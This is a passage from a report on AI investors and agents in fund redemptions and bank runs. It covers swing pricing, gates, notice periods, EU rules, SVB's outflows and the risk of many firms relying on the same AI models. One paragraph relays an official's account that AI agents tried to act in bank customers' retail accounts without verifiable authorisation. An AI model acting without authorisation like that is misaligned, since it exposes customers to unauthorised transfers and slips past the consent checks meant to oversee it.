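At a price of 0.80, fear that others will redeem can no longer cause a run. Investors redeem only below 0.40, the point below which mass redemption is best for the fund as a whole. A price of 0.90 covers only half the cost, but it still cuts by almost two-thirds the range in which this fear can cause a run.

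There is some evidence that swing pricing works in practice. *Swing Pricing and Fragility in Open-End Mutual Funds* (Jin, Kacperczyk and colleagues, 2022) studied UK corporate bond funds and found that it removed the advantage of leaving first and significantly reduced redemptions when markets were under stress. However, the manager has to estimate the cost of selling, which is hardest in a crisis.

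Swing pricing would do less to reduce the hot stove effect, since a default would still leave stayers with nothing. At fundamentals of 0.80, if everyone else stays, a Q-learning investor would prefer to redeem after seven defaults in a row instead of five. The chance of seven in a row is about 1 in 78,000, compared with 1 in 3,125 for five. Some investors might still leave by mistake, but they would no longer reduce the payoff of those who stayed, so their mistakes would not push others to leave.

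### Slowing redemptions down

A fund can also require investors to announce a redemption days or weeks before they get paid, which gives the manager time to sell assets at better prices. In the study's terms, this lowers both illiquidity and the no-redemption bound. But it might do little to change the Q-learning investors' redemptions under default risk, since illiquidity barely affected them when the investors' signals were precise.

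A gate limits how much money investors can withdraw at one time. Suppose the fund in the study redeemed at most five shares a day and divided the cash equally among everyone who asked. If all thirty active investors asked on the first day, each would get a sixth of their money. The fund would keep assets worth 43.75 for the 45 remaining shares, or about 0.97 per share. If they kept asking, the fund would finish paying them after six days, with the same total damage as in a sudden run. The gate helps only if the manager finds better prices in the meantime or some investors change their minds.

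Gates can also encourage investors to redeem early, before the fund suspends withdrawals. In March 2020, some US money market funds could impose gates or fees once their most liquid assets fell below 30 percent of the total. Investors left faster when a fund was close to that limit, and in 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission removed the link between the limit and the use of gates or fees. An AI investor that monitors a fund's published figures might notice sooner than most people that the fund is nearing such a limit.

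EU law now requires most open-ended funds, which let investors redeem their shares, to have at least two of these tools ready, chosen from a list that includes gates, longer notice periods, redemption fees and swing pricing. Money market funds need only one. Managers can also suspend redemptions in exceptional circumstances. Member states had to apply the main provisions of the law, Directive 2024/927, from 16 April 2026.

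These rules apply whether a person or a program redeems, so the manager doesn't need to know which customers use AI. That makes them more practical than most of the bulletin's proposals. But a manager who has a tool may not use it in time, and the US funds that Chen and colleagues studied often left theirs unused.

Reacting faster than other investors is of limited use in a mutual fund, because all orders that arrive before the day's deadline normally get the same price. A program that redeems within a millisecond of bad news has no advantage over a person who redeems an hour later, as long as both meet the deadline.

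### Deposits that could leave in minutes

A bank, by contrast, pays customers in the order they ask, so a fast program can withdraw its money before the bank runs short. Barr (2026) discussed this danger in *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence*, a speech in Milan on 16 November.

Barr warned that agents could notice a better interest rate or signs of trouble and move a customer's deposits automatically. A bank run could then happen within minutes, according to *AI丨聯儲局官員警告 智能體自動轉帳或加速銀行擠提* (2026), a report in the Hong Kong financial newspaper 信報財經新聞. Reuters' *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) adds that even legitimate agents could overwhelm traditional safeguards.

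Before the ECB study, the IMF's *Containing Technology-Driven Bank Runs* (2024) described tools that could instantly spread a customer's money across banks based on criteria such as interest rates or perceived safety. These tools might even open new accounts for customers who had uploaded the necessary documents. The article says bank runs could become much more frequent, but stresses that the technology's effect is uncertain.

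Bank runs are already much faster than they used to be. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion from Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) in about eight hours on 9 March 2023, according to IEP Bocconi's *Crisis Preparedness in the Era of Digital Banking*. SVB lost 24 percent of its deposits in a day, whereas the worst outflows at banks in the 2008 financial crisis ranged from about 6 to 18 percent in a month. A central rule on how much cash and easily sold assets banks must hold still assumes a crisis lasting 30 days.

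The ECB study can't show how much faster AI would make a run, because its investors all choose at the same time. An agent that moves deposits might not resemble either type of investor in the study. A customer could tell it to move the money if the bank's share price falls by 10 percent. If many customers used the same rule, they would leave together without any learning or reasoning about each other.

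The agents' reason for moving the money also matters. If they are responding to a risk that the bank will fail, deposit insurance removes most of the reason to leave. If they are moving the money to earn a better interest rate, insurance makes no difference, or even makes it easier to leave for a smaller bank that pays more. Withdrawals made for a better rate aren't a run by themselves, since one customer's withdrawal doesn't make the other bank's rate more attractive to the next. But they could drain a bank's cash and give uninsured customers a reason to worry.

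### Why bank runs by agents may be unlikely for now

Experts told American Banker that an AI agent is unlikely to move all consumers' deposits out of their banks soon, because of technical hurdles and depositor inertia (Crosman, 2026, *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*).

Inertia is a good reason to expect slow adoption. People who have kept money in a low-interest account for years may not bother to set up an agent that moves it. Once they have, their inertia stops protecting the bank and may even work against it, because turning the agent off also takes effort.

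A run also doesn't need to involve all consumers, as SVB's failure showed. Around 90 percent of its deposits were uninsured, and its ten largest depositors held $13.3 billion, or 8 percent of the total. A few companies that let agents manage their cash could therefore matter more in a run than many households. The experts' assessment is convincing for ordinary banks with many small, insured customers, but less so for a bank like SVB.

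Barr said that major banks had found agents trying to act in retail accounts without verifiable authorisation. He called for safeguards, including proof that the customer agreed to a specific action and technical limits on what agents can do.

Proof of consent would protect customers from theft and mistakes, but it wouldn't stop a run by customers who had agreed to the transfers. An hourly limit on how much money an agent can move would slow such a run, but, like a gate at a fund, it might lead agents to move money earlier to avoid getting stuck.

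### Speed and shared models

Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann, in VoxEU's *AI financial crises*, think that AI could either amplify or calm a crisis, depending on how severe the shock is, what goals the AI has, and how its actions affect other investors' incentives. But stress that once took days or weeks to develop can now take minutes or hours, and they expect future crises to be more intense as a result.

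The ECB experiments support the first half of this argument. The same Q-learning program stayed in sound funds when payoffs were certain and left them when the funds could default. The experiments provide no evidence for the second half, because the game does not vary how fast anything happens.

Danielsson and Uthemann have also warned that firms that rely on the same few AI suppliers may see risks in the same way. Barr said in Milan that traders who use a small group of models trained on overlapping data could react alike to news, and that a flaw in those models could disrupt the whole market.

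The ECB raised the same concern two days later in *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (Weistroffer, 2026), a special feature in its twice-yearly review of risks. According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), the feature says that banks and asset managers increasingly use AI for credit scoring, fraud detection and portfolio management. Even firms that use AI for different tasks could face the same risks if they depend on the same suppliers.

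In the first ECB experiment, thirty copies of one language model with the same prompt still made different choices, which complicates this worry. But a shared model can be dangerous even if its answers vary. Suppose a million customers ask the same chatbot about a troubled fund, and it advises 20 percent of them to redeem. If a new version gives that advice to 60 percent, the expected number of people advised to redeem rises from 200,000 to 600,000, although nothing about the fund has changed. Supervisors may therefore need to test each major update of a widely used model, as well as ask firms which supplier they use.

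There is little sign that the ECB study directly influenced these officials. Breeden doesn't cite it in her speech, and the Reuters and EconoTimes reports on Barr's speech don't mention it.

Officials also have other worries about AI. Reuters reports that 87 percent of contacts in the Federal Reserve's November 2026 survey named AI as a salient risk to the financial system. They cited cyberattacks, complex financing and the possibility that disappointing AI earnings would bring down share prices.

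Disappointing earnings could cause redemptions even if no AI system makes an investment decision. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) says that the share prices of AI-related companies depend on very ambitious earnings expectations. ECB vice president Boris Vujčić warned in November that funds' AI investments could lose value if those expectations change. Redemptions and forced sales could then add to the losses, especially at funds that have borrowed money or hold only a few large positions.
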